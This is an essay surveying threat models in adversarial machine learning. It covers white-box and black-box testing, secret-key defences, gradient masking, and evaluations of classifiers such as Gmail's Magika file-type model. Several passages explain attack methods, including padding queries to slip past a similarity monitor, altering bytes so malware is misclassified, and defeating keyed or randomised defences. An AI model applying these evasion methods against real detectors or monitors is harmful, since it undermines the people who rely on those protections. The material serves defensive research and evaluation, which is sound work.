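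The two attackers also set off very different numbers of alarms, which their success rates don't show. Someone with a copy of the detector can test every image in private and submit only those that pass. If any image will do, a 25% success rate means an average of four private attempts and no alarms. An attacker who doesn't know the detector has to submit each image to find out whether it passes, and at a 19% success rate will set off about four alarms on average before getting one through. The owner might block the account after the first. This difference is a better argument for testing with limited knowledge than the small gap between 19% and 25%.

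Miller and colleagues also argue that attacking takes far more computing time than defending. On their equipment, creating an image that fooled the classifier took 0.72 seconds on average, while checking an image for tampering took 0.00114 seconds, so the attacker needed about 630 times as long as the defender (they put it at about 700). Fooling the detector as well takes even longer. But an attacker doesn't have to create images as fast as the defender checks them. At 0.72 seconds each, one machine can produce 120,000 images a day, and a fraudster may need only one. The difference in computing time matters mainly for attackers who need many disguised inputs, such as spammers.

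### Leaks without an insider

An attacker can learn about a defence without an insider's help. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) recount two cases from a MITRE catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A badly configured server exposed source code and credentials belonging to the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The email security company Proofpoint put its model's outputs in the headers of scanned emails, and researchers collected enough of these outputs to train a substitute model.

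Sometimes the owner publishes the model. Gmail used a neural network called Magika to identify each attachment's file type and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had released Magika openly, and Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that Gmail was running the same weights (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*). So the researchers, most of them at Google, could mount a white-box attack without inside knowledge of the model. In tests on seven common file formats, changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files, and the files still worked. Google has since given Gmail a different version.

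Public standards can also make it realistic to assume that an attacker knows the defence. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) examines a defence for neural networks that compress images. An earlier study had tested it only against attackers who did not account for the defence when computing their attacks. The 2026 paper calls this unrealistic and contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle, because the designs of standard compression systems are public. It adds tests against attackers who know the defence.

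So the insider argument holds only for defences that are custom-built, stay on the owner's machines and give outsiders no visible response. An evaluator who relies on it should say which parts of the system meet those conditions. Parts of the same product can differ, as in Magika's case, where outsiders had the file-type model but not the scanners behind it.

### What attackers may change and who moves first

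Real attackers may know less than a white-box attacker, but they often have more freedom to choose and change inputs. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked at well over fifty papers on defences. Nearly all of the papers gave the attacker a randomly chosen input and allowed only a small change to it. Gilmer and colleagues regard these setups as toy games that don't correspond to any specific security problem.

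They want security researchers to take the threat model from a real system instead. What attackers are free to submit varies a great deal from one system to another:

| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A change that no human could notice | None that they found compelling |
| Any change that keeps the content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, whose viewers will tolerate odd cropping |
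| Anything that seems innocent | A voicemail that gives a hidden command to a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries the payload | Spam with its advertisement, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" calls it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes to a randomly chosen piece of malware, when they can rewrite or encrypt the whole program. It makes the same objection to a popular example in the research, in which an attacker puts subtle markings on a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars. Knocking the sign over is easier and works every time, and the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

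An experiment with handwritten digits shows how much this freedom matters. The best defence at the time was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker alter the background freely, provided the digit stayed readable, and the defence failed every time. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the weights, architecture or training data. The median number of queries before the classifier made a mistake was six.

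A defence can withstand experts who have the model's weights but may make only small changes to the input, and still fail against an outsider who makes larger changes with a pen.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who changes nothing and just submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed made the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, and so more vulnerable to this attacker. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, had helped to popularise tests based on small changes. In a separate passage, he disagrees with part of this reasoning. He argues that the number of mistakes matters less for security than how easy they are to find and repeat, and whether other models share them. A classifier with a few predictable mistakes may therefore be less secure than one with many scattered ones. His argument relies on the same distinction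 between whether mistakes exist and whether an attacker can reach them.

Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train a filter to recognise them. That doesn't work when the defender has to commit first, because attackers can design their method around the finished filter and there is no fixed pattern to learn. Carlini and Wagner broke several detectors by designing attacks against them after they were built. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it was still unclear whether those detectors might have been useful for responding to attacks already under way, as defenders did with image spam.

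The answers can also limit what the attacker knows. In one example from Gilmer and colleagues, someone tries to get pornographic images past a social media site's filter. The site might ban the account after the first failed upload, so it could be reasonable to assume that the attacker can make only a few queries and doesn't know the model. But they end by cautioning that at least 18 defences tested under the standard rules passed their designers' tests and later failed, because the attacks in those tests were too weak to find existing adversarial examples.

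### The system around the model

Kevin Eykholt, an IBM researcher who had helped design the stop-sign attack, asked in a 2020 talk whether it is futile to protect against white-box attackers. In the abstract of *Revisiting the adversarial machine learning threat landscape*, he observes that many defences designed for white-box attackers fail against black-box ones, because they only make adversarial examples harder to discover. He concludes that researchers should concentrate on black-box tests, but this evidence doesn't justify dropping white-box tests. Extra knowledge can't make the best attack weaker, so the white-box tests that these defences passed must have been poor. Adding a black-box test is a good way to catch that.

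Eykholt and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that researchers demand near-perfection from defences while letting attackers assume almost anything. In the usual test, the model is isolated and can't react to an attack, and the attacker can query it for as long as they like. A deployed model is usually one component of a system with access controls, logs and staff who can investigate.

Eykholt and colleagues criticize an attack published in 2023 on a hospital system for detecting improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to open a particular record and makes other requests to cover it up. The attack assumed white-box access to the model, which Eykholt and colleagues doubt that medical staff would have. When the attacker could see the whole access log, the attack hid 77% of the target requests and all of the covering ones. With partial knowledge, the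 figures fell to 70% and 25%.

Even the assumption of partial knowledge was generous to the attacker. By the critics' count, 30% of a week's log is nearly 25,000 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140, not counting anything learned from colleagues. A doctor who got the rest from the IT department would have an accomplice there who could bypass the detector altogether. This is Miller and colleagues' insider argument applied to a concrete case, and it is more persuasive here because the critics can identify who would hold each piece of information.

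Eykholt and colleagues then tested whether a system could detect attacks by monitoring its queries. Attacks that query repeatedly send many nearly identical inputs, so a monitor can compare each query with the previous 50 and raise an alarm if it is too similar to one of them. Without a monitor, a black-box attack on an image classifier succeeded in all 100 trials, after about 72 queries on average, even though the classifier had been trained on adversarial examples. With the monitor, the attack succeeded before an alarm in only 13 trials.

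Eykholt and colleagues also ran white-box attacks through the monitor, but those results are of little use, because an attacker who has the weights can work on a private copy and send only the finished file. A black-box attacker can also get around the monitor by padding the attack with harmless queries. Sending 35 rounds of them between the suspicious queries raised the number of successes to 23, and with more padding the attack almost always succeeded. Eykholt and colleagues argue that padding takes time and money, and that the attacker has to guess how far back the monitor looks. They acknowledge that monitoring doesn't stop someone who uses ordinary-looking queries to train a substitute model and then attacks the substitute.

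An attacker could also spread the queries over many accounts, so the monitor would have to compare queries across all accounts. The researchers found no false alarms when they tested this on three collections of ordinary images and voice commands, the largest with 117,577 items. A mail filter would be a harder test, because thousands of people may legitimately send the same attachment.

The Gmail attack shows that the surrounding system can help either the attacker or the defender. The mail service blocked files with names ending in ".exe" and seemed to send any file ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner, however Magika classified it. To get a malicious PDF through, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues had to remove the ending from its name, which could make the victim's computer less likely to open it. But without that ending, Magika's classification determined which scanner checked the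 file, so they never had to fool the PDF scanner. Testing that scanner alone, even with a white-box attacker, would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers repaired Magika, they aimed to make attacks difficult enough that Magika would no longer be the weakest part of the system, even if adversarial examples remained.

### Current practice

White-box testing is still the norm in much of the field. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) calls it the "established" threat model, but notes that its method would also work with black-box attackers.

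*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) runs both kinds of test on malware detectors that adjust as malware changes over time. Its white-box attacker alters the numbers that the detector computes from a file, while its black-box attacker has to alter real Windows programs so that they still run. Because the attackers differ in what they may change as well as in what they know, comparing their success rates can't show how much the extra knowledge helped. Measuring that would take a white-box attacker who also has to produce working files, like the one in the Gmail study.

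## The case for counting some secrets as protection

Some researchers want to treat certain secrets about a classifier like passwords. A password system isn't broken just because someone who knows the password can log in. These researchers agree with the strict view that attackers will learn the design, but they think a defender can still rely on a small secret if it will stay secret and makes attacks measurably harder.

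### Two tests for a secret

Carlini and colleagues require that a secret be easy for its owner to replace and that queries reveal nothing about it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. For example, a malware detector could check a new random half of its features in each file. Even if attackers know this rule, they cannot predict the next half from earlier ones. They can still look for a disguise that works on most draws, as Athalye and colleagues did against several randomised defences.

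Carlini and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a secret that fails as protection, in which a defender adds the same random vector to every network output. In the invented malware detector, this would be like adding a secret 0.37 to every score. An attacker who can work out that a file should score 1.8 would see 2.17 and could find the secret by subtraction after one query.

Most of the secrets that defenders rely on are harder to judge:

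| Secret | Can the owner easily replace it? | Can queries reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random values for each input | Yes, the system does so every time | No, past values don't predict the next ones |
| Fixed offset added to the output | Yes | Yes, by subtraction |
| Key that scrambles each input | Choosing a new key is instant, but the owner may have to retrain the model to use it | The key may be safe even if queries reveal a lot about the model |
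| Model weights | Only by retraining, and the new model may make similar mistakes | Often enough to build a useful copy |
| Hidden detector | Only by building or training another one | Only if outsiders can see how the system responds to it |

The entry for weights rests partly on a theorem. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier from labelled examples, an attacker can efficiently copy the learned classifier to any desired accuracy. The attacker runs the same learning algorithm, using the classifier's verdicts as labels. The theorem assumes an algorithm that reliably finds nearly the best classifier of its type, and they acknowledge that practical algorithms may not. When they tested this copying method on spam filters trained on Enron emails, the better learning algorithm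 also made the filter easier to copy.

Carlini and colleagues' tests are about whether a secret will stay secret. An attacker who can manage without it will get through anyway, so the defender also has to show what the secret is worth. If $K$ is everything there is to know about the system and $S(k)$ is again the highest success rate that an attacker with knowledge $k$ can achieve, the value of a secret $s$ is

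$$V(s) = S(K) - S(K \setminus s)$$

Suppose an attacker who knows everything gets 90% of malware past the detector, and the best attacker without the key gets 30% past. Keeping the key secret then lowers the attacker's success rate by 60 percentage points. But evaluators never observe that reduction directly. They only measure the attacks they tried, and a weak attack without the key makes the key look more valuable than it is.

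### Defences with a secret key

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed giving a classifier a secret key, like a cipher's. The key determines how to shuffle an image's pixels, and the owner shuffles every image this way, both in training and before classification. Shuffled images look like noise to a person, but the network can learn from them because the shuffle is always the same. An attacker without the key doesn't know the shuffle and so cannot compute the gradient for the original image.

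Taran and colleagues chose a grey-box test. Their attacker knows the architecture and training data, and can see the label the classifier gives to any input, but doesn't know the secret key. They reasoned that every secure algorithm contains some secret, so defences that assume a white-box attacker would rarely be of practical use.

The tests of the defence used 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 1,000 of clothing. On the digits, four attacks made an ordinary classifier misclassify 92% to 100% of images, while the keyed classifier misclassified 9% to 18%. On the clothing, the ordinary classifier misclassified 61% to 100% and the keyed classifier 12% to 28%. The shuffling also raised the error rate when there was no attack, from 1% to as much as 3% on the digits and from about 8% to 11% on the clothing.

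An attacker won't find the key by trial and error, because an image of 784 pixels can be shuffled in 784! ways, a number with more than 1,900 digits. But this matters only if the attacker needs the key, and the experiment was a weak test of that. Taran and colleagues seem to have made their adversarial examples on the ordinary classifier and then tested them on the keyed one. Their threat model also allows the attacker to train substitutes with other keys, or to alter an image a little at a time and watch the labels. They left attacks that don't use gradients for future work.

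*Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) points out that such attacks still work on keyed classifiers, because they don't need the key. It proposes training several models with different keys and having them vote. A later survey, *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022), nevertheless says the idea behind these defences is to give the attacker no useful information about the model while the key stays secret. That is too strong for any system that answers queries, since every answer gives the attacker information about the model.

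Attackers also began to design methods specifically for keyed defences. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) developed an attack that defeated an existing keyed defence but was less effective against their own, which re-encodes each image with a small neural network before classifying it. The secret is the random seed that the defender uses to set up and train that network, and stronger general-purpose attacks needed it. Rusu and colleagues stress that a defence that looks robust in standard tests still needs testing against a broad range of attacks designed for it.

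A stricter test lets the attacker reason about the key. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) gives the attacker everything except the key, a fixed string of secret bits. The attacker treats the string as a random draw and, not knowing how the defender generated it, averages over several plausible methods, each with its own probability that a bit is 1. This is close to Shannon's assumption that the enemy knows the probability of each key. It is a much better test than letting the attacker ignore the key, because an input that works for most plausible keys will probably work for the real one.

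### When a key leaks

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) applies Carlini and colleagues' two tests to its own key. It holds that nobody can extract the key from the model or the training data, and that the owner can replace it by retraining the model. Retraining is quick for a small image classifier but can be slow and expensive for a large model. An attacker who has the old key can use it until retraining is finished, and the new key may not stop the attacker even then.

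Taran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who sees the shuffled image can easily work out the key, or train a network to imitate the shuffling and compute gradients through that network. They therefore assume that the classifier runs on a protected server or chip. They also want each copy of the system to have its own key. Someone who took apart one self-driving car, for example, would then learn only that car's key, but the manufacturer would have to train a separate classifier for each car.

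Designers can choose how much of a system fails when one secret leaks. *SPRINT* (2025) describes how to identify which AI image generator produced a picture, and its security claim holds only while the verifier's secret stays unknown. If one generator's secret leaks, the system can no longer verify that generator's images, but if a secret shared across the whole system leaks, the whole system fails. The claim does not cover leaks through trickery or careless implementation. These exclusions are broad, but the reader can see exactly what they are.

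*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) measures the effect of a leaked key. It combines four models, each with its own key. Accuracy under attack stayed high when the attacker knew one key or none, whereas a leak greatly reduces the accuracy of a defence with a single key. More defenders could run this experiment. *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* (2022), for instance, divides grey-box attacks into three types but assumes that the key is private in all three.

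### Defences drawn from a pool

A defender can also build many versions of a defence and choose among them at random. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) protected image classifiers with autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their input. They trained the autoencoders only on normal images, so that they should copy normal images well and unusual ones badly. If the copy differs too much from the original, MagNet rejects the image. Otherwise it gives the copy to the classifier, since copying may have removed any small malicious changes.

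An attacker who knew the autoencoder's parameters could fool the system every time. Meng and Chen thought it would be very difficult to stop such an attacker, and turned to cryptography for an alternative. A good cipher is secure because there are too many keys to try. So they trained a pool of autoencoders and had MagNet pick one at random, for each session or even for each image. The training minimised

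$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\bigl(x, a_i(x)\bigr) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\bigl(a_i(x), \bar{a}(x)\bigr)$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the copy of image $x$ that autoencoder $i$ produces, $\bar{a}(x)$ is the average of all $n$ copies, and MSE is the average squared difference between two images. The total is low when each copy is close to the original but the copies differ from one another. A larger $\alpha$ makes the autoencoders more varied and the copies less accurate.

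Against the strongest attack Meng and Chen knew, keeping the defence's parameters secret raised accuracy from 0% to 80%, even when the attacker knew everything else about the defence. They said that this depended on adversarial examples for one autoencoder rarely working on another, and left a rigorous analysis of that assumption to others.

Six months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* that the assumption fails. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, different from the defender's 16, and searched for images that fooled all 32. They kept to MagNet's threat model and never used the defender's parameters. The images fooled the defender's system 99% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% of the time on small colour photographs. They made the classifier give a particular wrong answer, which is harder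 than making it give any wrong answer. The attack needed larger changes to the images than an attack on an unprotected classifier, by 37% on the digits and 50% on the photographs.

The secret therefore gave almost no protection, although it did reasonably well on both tests. The owner could train new autoencoders, and a random choice for each image is hard to predict. But with a good cipher, being able to read messages under one key doesn't help an attacker read messages under another. MagNet's autoencoders lacked this property because they had all learned the same task from the same kind of images, so an image that fooled 32 of them usually fooled the rest. MagNet did not meet Huang and colleagues' condition that different random choices produce substantially different classifiers.

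Vorobeychik and Li's model shows why such differences are hard to get. Suppose a defender tosses a coin for each input to choose between two classifiers, and an attacker has an input that is certain to fool one of them. If the two disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs, the attack succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \Delta) = 1 - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}$$

Two classifiers that are each wrong on 2% of inputs can disagree on at most 4%, so the attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. Making the classifiers more accurate helps the attacker, because they then agree more often. In this model, the two are assumed to disagree as often on the attacker's inputs as on ordinary ones. A defender can try to build classifiers that disagree more often on adversarial examples, as Meng and Chen tried to do, but has to show that they do.

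In the Enron experiments, choosing randomly between two filters that used different features made the defence harder to copy, but the benefit faded as the filters got more training data. Vorobeychik and Li also found that random choice is best against an attacker who picks one input carefully. Against indiscriminate attacks such as mass spam, the defender usually does better by always using the more accurate classifier.

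Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who claims grey-box security should attack the defence with adversarial examples made on their own copy of it. Such examples give a far better estimate of how much a secret protects the model than examples made on an unprotected model.

### Hiding whether a classifier has a defence

A company could hide something even more basic, which is whether it has defended its classifier at all. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested whether this helps. They ran nine attacks using 181 image classifiers, some ordinary and some with published defences against adversarial examples. The attacker made adversarial examples on a substitute and then submitted them to a different model, without being able to query it first. On average, the target's error rates were:

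| Target | No attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| Defended, CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| Undefended, ImageNet | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| Defended, ImageNet | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

On two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attackers did better using a defended substitute when the target was defended and an undefended substitute when it wasn't. The substitute's defence didn't have to be the same as the target's. Knowing whether the target is defended therefore helps an attacker, and Fenaux and colleagues conclude that the owner can benefit from hiding this.

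An invented game shows how. The numbers are the attacker's chances of success:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Defended substitute | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If the owner announces that the target is undefended, the attacker uses an undefended substitute and succeeds with probability 0.9. If the owner announces that it is defended, the attacker uses a defended substitute and succeeds with probability 0.6. An owner who has to announce the choice should therefore defend the target.

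Now suppose the owner uses the undefended model with probability $q$ and hides which model is in use. The attacker's chances are

$$0.9q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.7q \quad \text{(undefended substitute)}$$
$$0.5q + 0.6(1-q) = 0.6 - 0.1q \quad \text{(defended substitute)}$$

The attacker will pick the substitute with the better chance, so the owner wants the larger of the two numbers to be as small as possible. This happens at $q = 0.5$, where both equal 0.55. Hiding an even mix therefore lowers the attacker's chance from 0.60 to 0.55.

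The owner can make the policy public and hide only the result of the coin toss, just as a cipher's design can be public if its key is secret. An attacker who knows that the owner tosses a fair coin, but not how it landed, can't succeed with probability above 0.55. An owner who always defends the model but doesn't say so has no such guarantee, because an attacker who guesses the policy succeeds with probability 0.6.

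How often the owner tosses the coin also matters. If the owner tosses it once and then uses the same model for a year, the attacker can find out the result by testing. An example made on an undefended substitute works 90% of the time on the undefended model and 20% on the defended one, so a single success raises the probability that the target is undefended from 50% to 82%. An attacker who uses one such test to choose the next substitute succeeds with probability 0.69. An attacker who is sure of the result succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.6, depending on the model, for an average of 0.75. Both 0.69 and 0.75 are worse for the owner than the 0.6 from announcing a defended model. In this game, a single toss is worth hiding only if the chance that the attacker learns the result is below 25%. Tossing again for every input avoids the problem, because the attacker can't use one result to predict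 the next.

Secrecy helped much less in the real measurements than in the invented game. Fenaux and colleagues compared an attacker who knows whether the target is defended with one who doesn't, for each of the nine attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In seven of the 18 cases, knowing didn't help the attacker. In the other 11, it raised the error rate by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the gain was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

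The gain is small because defending the model is nearly always the right choice. Mixing in undefended models can help partly because they make fewer mistakes on ordinary images. The best mix used undefended models at most 22% of the time. In that 22% case, the attack added more errors to undefended models than to defended ones, and the undefended models made fewer errors in total only because they had started with fewer.

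Fenaux and colleagues' more important finding for evaluators is that earlier tests used the wrong substitute models, making adversarial examples only on undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, the best such attack raised the error rate of defended models by 4.6 points, whereas the best attack with a defended substitute raised it by 17.2. Anyone who relied on the earlier tests would have greatly overestimated how much protection came from keeping the weights secret.

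### Who searches for flaws in a closed system

Fenaux and colleagues take the attacker as given, but secrecy also affects who chooses to look for flaws. Park and Park find that closed systems favour criminals in equilibrium, a state in which nobody would gain by acting differently.

Two forces produce this result. When many people examine the open system, each has a smaller chance of being first, which makes the closed system more attractive. But only people who expect a large reward will pay to examine it. If finding a flaw is worth $V$ to a searcher and examining the closed system costs $k$, the searcher chooses the closed system when

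$$V\,(P_{\text{closed}} - P_{\text{open}}) > k$$

where each $P$ is the searcher's chance of being first. In the earlier example, with a cost of \$10,000 and rewards of \$50,000 and \$5,000, the criminal will switch to the closed system if the chance of being first is more than 20 percentage points higher there. The honest researcher would need a difference of 200 points, which is impossible.

Secrecy can still work if it makes searching hard enough. In the simplest version of the model, with two searchers, Park and Park can guarantee their result only if the criminal's reward is at least twice the cost of examining the closed system. If the reward is smaller, both searchers may prefer the open system and leave the closed one alone. With many searchers, competition for the open system eventually drives some of them to the closed one.

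Park and Park do not model classifiers, and their assumptions fit some classifiers better than others. They assume that criminals tend to gain more from a flaw than researchers do. This is plausible for a widely used malware detector, since a criminal who evades it could gain access to thousands of computers, while a researcher who finds the flaw might get a modest payment and some recognition. It is less plausible for a filter that blocks rude comments, because a commenter gains almost nothing by evading it, while a researcher who breaks it could get a publication.

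The proof also assumes that at least some honest searchers can examine open systems without spending time or money, although Park and Park expect the conclusion to hold in practice even if everyone spends a little. Anyone can download an open classifier and run published attacks on it with little effort, but designing a new attack for an unfamiliar defence takes skill and time, even when the code is public. A popular email service will attract many searchers, but a fraud detector that one bank built for itself may attract none except criminals who want to rob that bank.

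The assumption that a reported flaw gets fixed fits classifiers worst. Park and Park expect their result to extend to systems with several flaws, because searchers can repeat the game after each discovery until no flaws are left. A classifier may have too many adversarial examples to eliminate this way, so who finds one first matters much less.

But owners can fix some of what researchers report. Google replaced the file-type model in Gmail, and a defender who learns that a whole method of attack works can redesign the defence to resist it. Park and Park's result is therefore more relevant to flaws in a defence's design, or in the software around the classifier, than to individual adversarial examples.

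For a keyed defence, Carlini and Wagner's result against MagNet doesn't conflict with the case for secrecy. If the owner publishes the design and hides only the key, researchers can generate their own keys and test the defence with little effort. MagNet's designers had published their code, and Carlini and Wagner used it to build the copy on which they made their attack.

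## Does a good score mean few adversarial examples or a weak attack?

Suppose a company attacks its own malware detector and the detector still blocks 80% of the disguised files. Perhaps most malware has no disguise that would work, or perhaps many disguises would work and the attack failed to find them. Both explanations fit the score, whether the attacker in the test had the detector's weights, a limited number of queries, or everything except a secret key.

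### What an attack misses

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, separated the two explanations with three formulas. The first is the adversarial risk, the expected loss when each input is replaced by the worst input the attacker is allowed to submit:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell\bigl(m_\theta(x'),\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

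Here $m_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an input with correct label $y$, and $N(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of $x$. The loss $\ell$ can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the risk 1 minus the accuracy. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large neural network, because there are too many permitted versions to try.

A test therefore uses an attack $f$, which chooses one version of each input, and measures

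$$\hat L(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\ell\bigl(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)),\, y\bigr)\bigr]$$

The difference is the classifier's obscurity to that attack:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta, f)$$

If 900 of 1,000 inputs have an adversarial example and the test attack finds one for 200 of them, the true risk is 0.9, the measured risk is 0.2 and the obscurity is the difference, 0.7. The tester knows only the measured risk. If a second attack succeeds on 500 inputs, the true risk must be at least 0.5, so the obscurity to the first attack is at least 0.3. More attacks can raise this minimum, but they cannot show that the remaining inputs have no adversarial examples.

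The tester can also combine attacks. If 50 of the first attack's 200 successes are on inputs where the second failed, the two together break 550 inputs, and the risk is at least 0.55. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the best attack on each input instead of the best single attack overall.

Obscurity in this sense is different from secrecy. A company could publish its weights, and its classifier could still have an obscurity of 0.7 to a clumsy attack. When the tester plays an outsider, the total has three parts, which the quantities from the case for realistic testing can separate:

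$$L - \hat L = (R_{\text{exists}} - R_{\text{informed}}) + (R_{\text{informed}} - R_{\text{outsider}}) + (R_{\text{outsider}} - \hat L)$$

Suppose that, with the computing power available, a fully informed attacker could break 850 of the 1,000 inputs and an outsider could break 600. Of the 0.7 obscurity, 0.05 then comes from examples that are too hard for anyone to find, 0.25 from information the outsider lacks, and 0.4 from the weakness of the test attack. Only the 0.25 is a benefit of secrecy. If the attack that broke 200 inputs had the weights, secrecy did not hinder it, and 0.65 of the 0.7 comes from the weakness of the attack.

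### Gradient masking

An attacker who has the weights can still miss most adversarial examples if the gradient doesn't show how to change the input. Suppose the invented malware detector rounds every score up to the next whole number. It still blocks any file that scores above 2, so its verdicts don't change. But a slight change to a feature no longer changes the score, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. This is called gradient masking, which means that a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though its adversarial examples remain.

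This would hardly affect an attacker who ignores gradients and simply tries different modifications. The malware that scored 3.5 now scores 4. Adding the printing library lowers its score to 3, and then adding the help menu lowers it to 2, so the detector lets it through.

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can mask gradients, and a way around each:

| What goes wrong | Example | What the attacker does instead |
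|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or incorrect | The defence turns smooth pixel values into steps | Runs the defence as usual, but replaces the steps with a smooth function when computing the gradient |
| The gradient changes at random | The defence resizes each image by a random amount | Averages the gradient over many random draws |
| The gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control | The defence processes each image through a long chain of calculations | Rewrites the problem so that the gradient need not pass through the chain |

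Gradient-free search is a more general remedy. Testing every pixel of an image separately would take too many queries, so Uesato and colleagues used a method from 1992 called SPSA, which changes all the pixels at once. It draws a random list $v$ with +1 or −1 for each pixel and compares the results on either side of the current image:

$$g = \frac{J(x + \delta v) - J(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

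$J$ is the quantity the attack tries to lower, such as the classifier's margin in favour of the right answer, and $\delta$ is the size of the change. If $J$ is roughly linear over that distance, the entry of $g$ for one pixel is that pixel's own effect plus the effects of all the others, each with a random sign. Over many draws the other pixels' effects cancel out, leaving an estimate of the gradient. Because $\delta$ is not infinitesimal, the estimate can reveal a slope where the exact gradient is zero.

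SPSA needs only the model's scores, so an outsider who can see them could run it too, given enough queries. But Uesato and colleagues describe gradient-free methods like SPSA as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones.

### The failures of 2018

Uesato and colleagues used these techniques on five defences for image classifiers. They first reproduced the kind of test that the designers had used, under standard conditions, and then attacked again:

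| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack | What the stronger attack used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, a neural network that cleans the image first | 75% | 0% | Gradients through the denoiser and classifier together |
| PixelDefend, which alters the image to look more like the training images | 75% | Under 10% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | About 1% | Gradients averaged over the random choices |
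| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Adversarial training | 47% | 47% | SPSA, which added almost nothing |

The denoiser's obscurity to the earlier attack was therefore at least 0.75, and PixelDefend's was at least 0.65. PixelDefend is slow to run and SPSA has to run it many times, so a longer search might have found more adversarial examples and raised its lower bound.

The denoiser's gradients worked, so gradient masking doesn't explain its failure. Its designers called their test "white-box" but made the adversarial examples on the classifier without the denoiser. The denoiser also won a competition against more than 100 attackers who didn't know which defence they faced. Someone who expects only such attackers could reasonably take that result as evidence of protection, but not as evidence that the denoiser had removed the adversarial examples.

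In a related experiment, a detector flagged images that had low probability under a statistical model of normal images. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal images, it caught 99.7% of adversarial examples made without taking the detector into account. When the attack also optimized for high probability under that model, the detector caught none.

Adversarial training is the exception in the table. The trainer repeatedly attacks the model and trains it on the resulting adversarial examples until it classifies more of them correctly. Training against one attack could teach a network to mask its gradients, so Uesato and colleagues checked it with SPSA. Accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under the gradient-based attack, and SPSA succeeded where the gradient-based attack failed on only 0.2% of images. They called this "far from conclusive", but it is the result to expect if the gradient-based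 attack was already finding nearly all the adversarial examples.

Athalye and colleagues reached similar results independently, with other attacks. Nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee, and Athalye's team examined all of them. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, keeping to the threat model in each original paper. They reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% with a substitute gradient instead of SPSA. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not reduce their accuracy below what the designers had reported.

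One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced that to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The model had not learned to resist a strong attack because the one used in training was weak.

### How an outsider can beat a white-box score

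The paper that introduced thermometer encoding contained a clue that its white-box attack was weak. That attack left the combined defence with 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples made on a different model left it with 67%, even though this second attack used less information about the defence.

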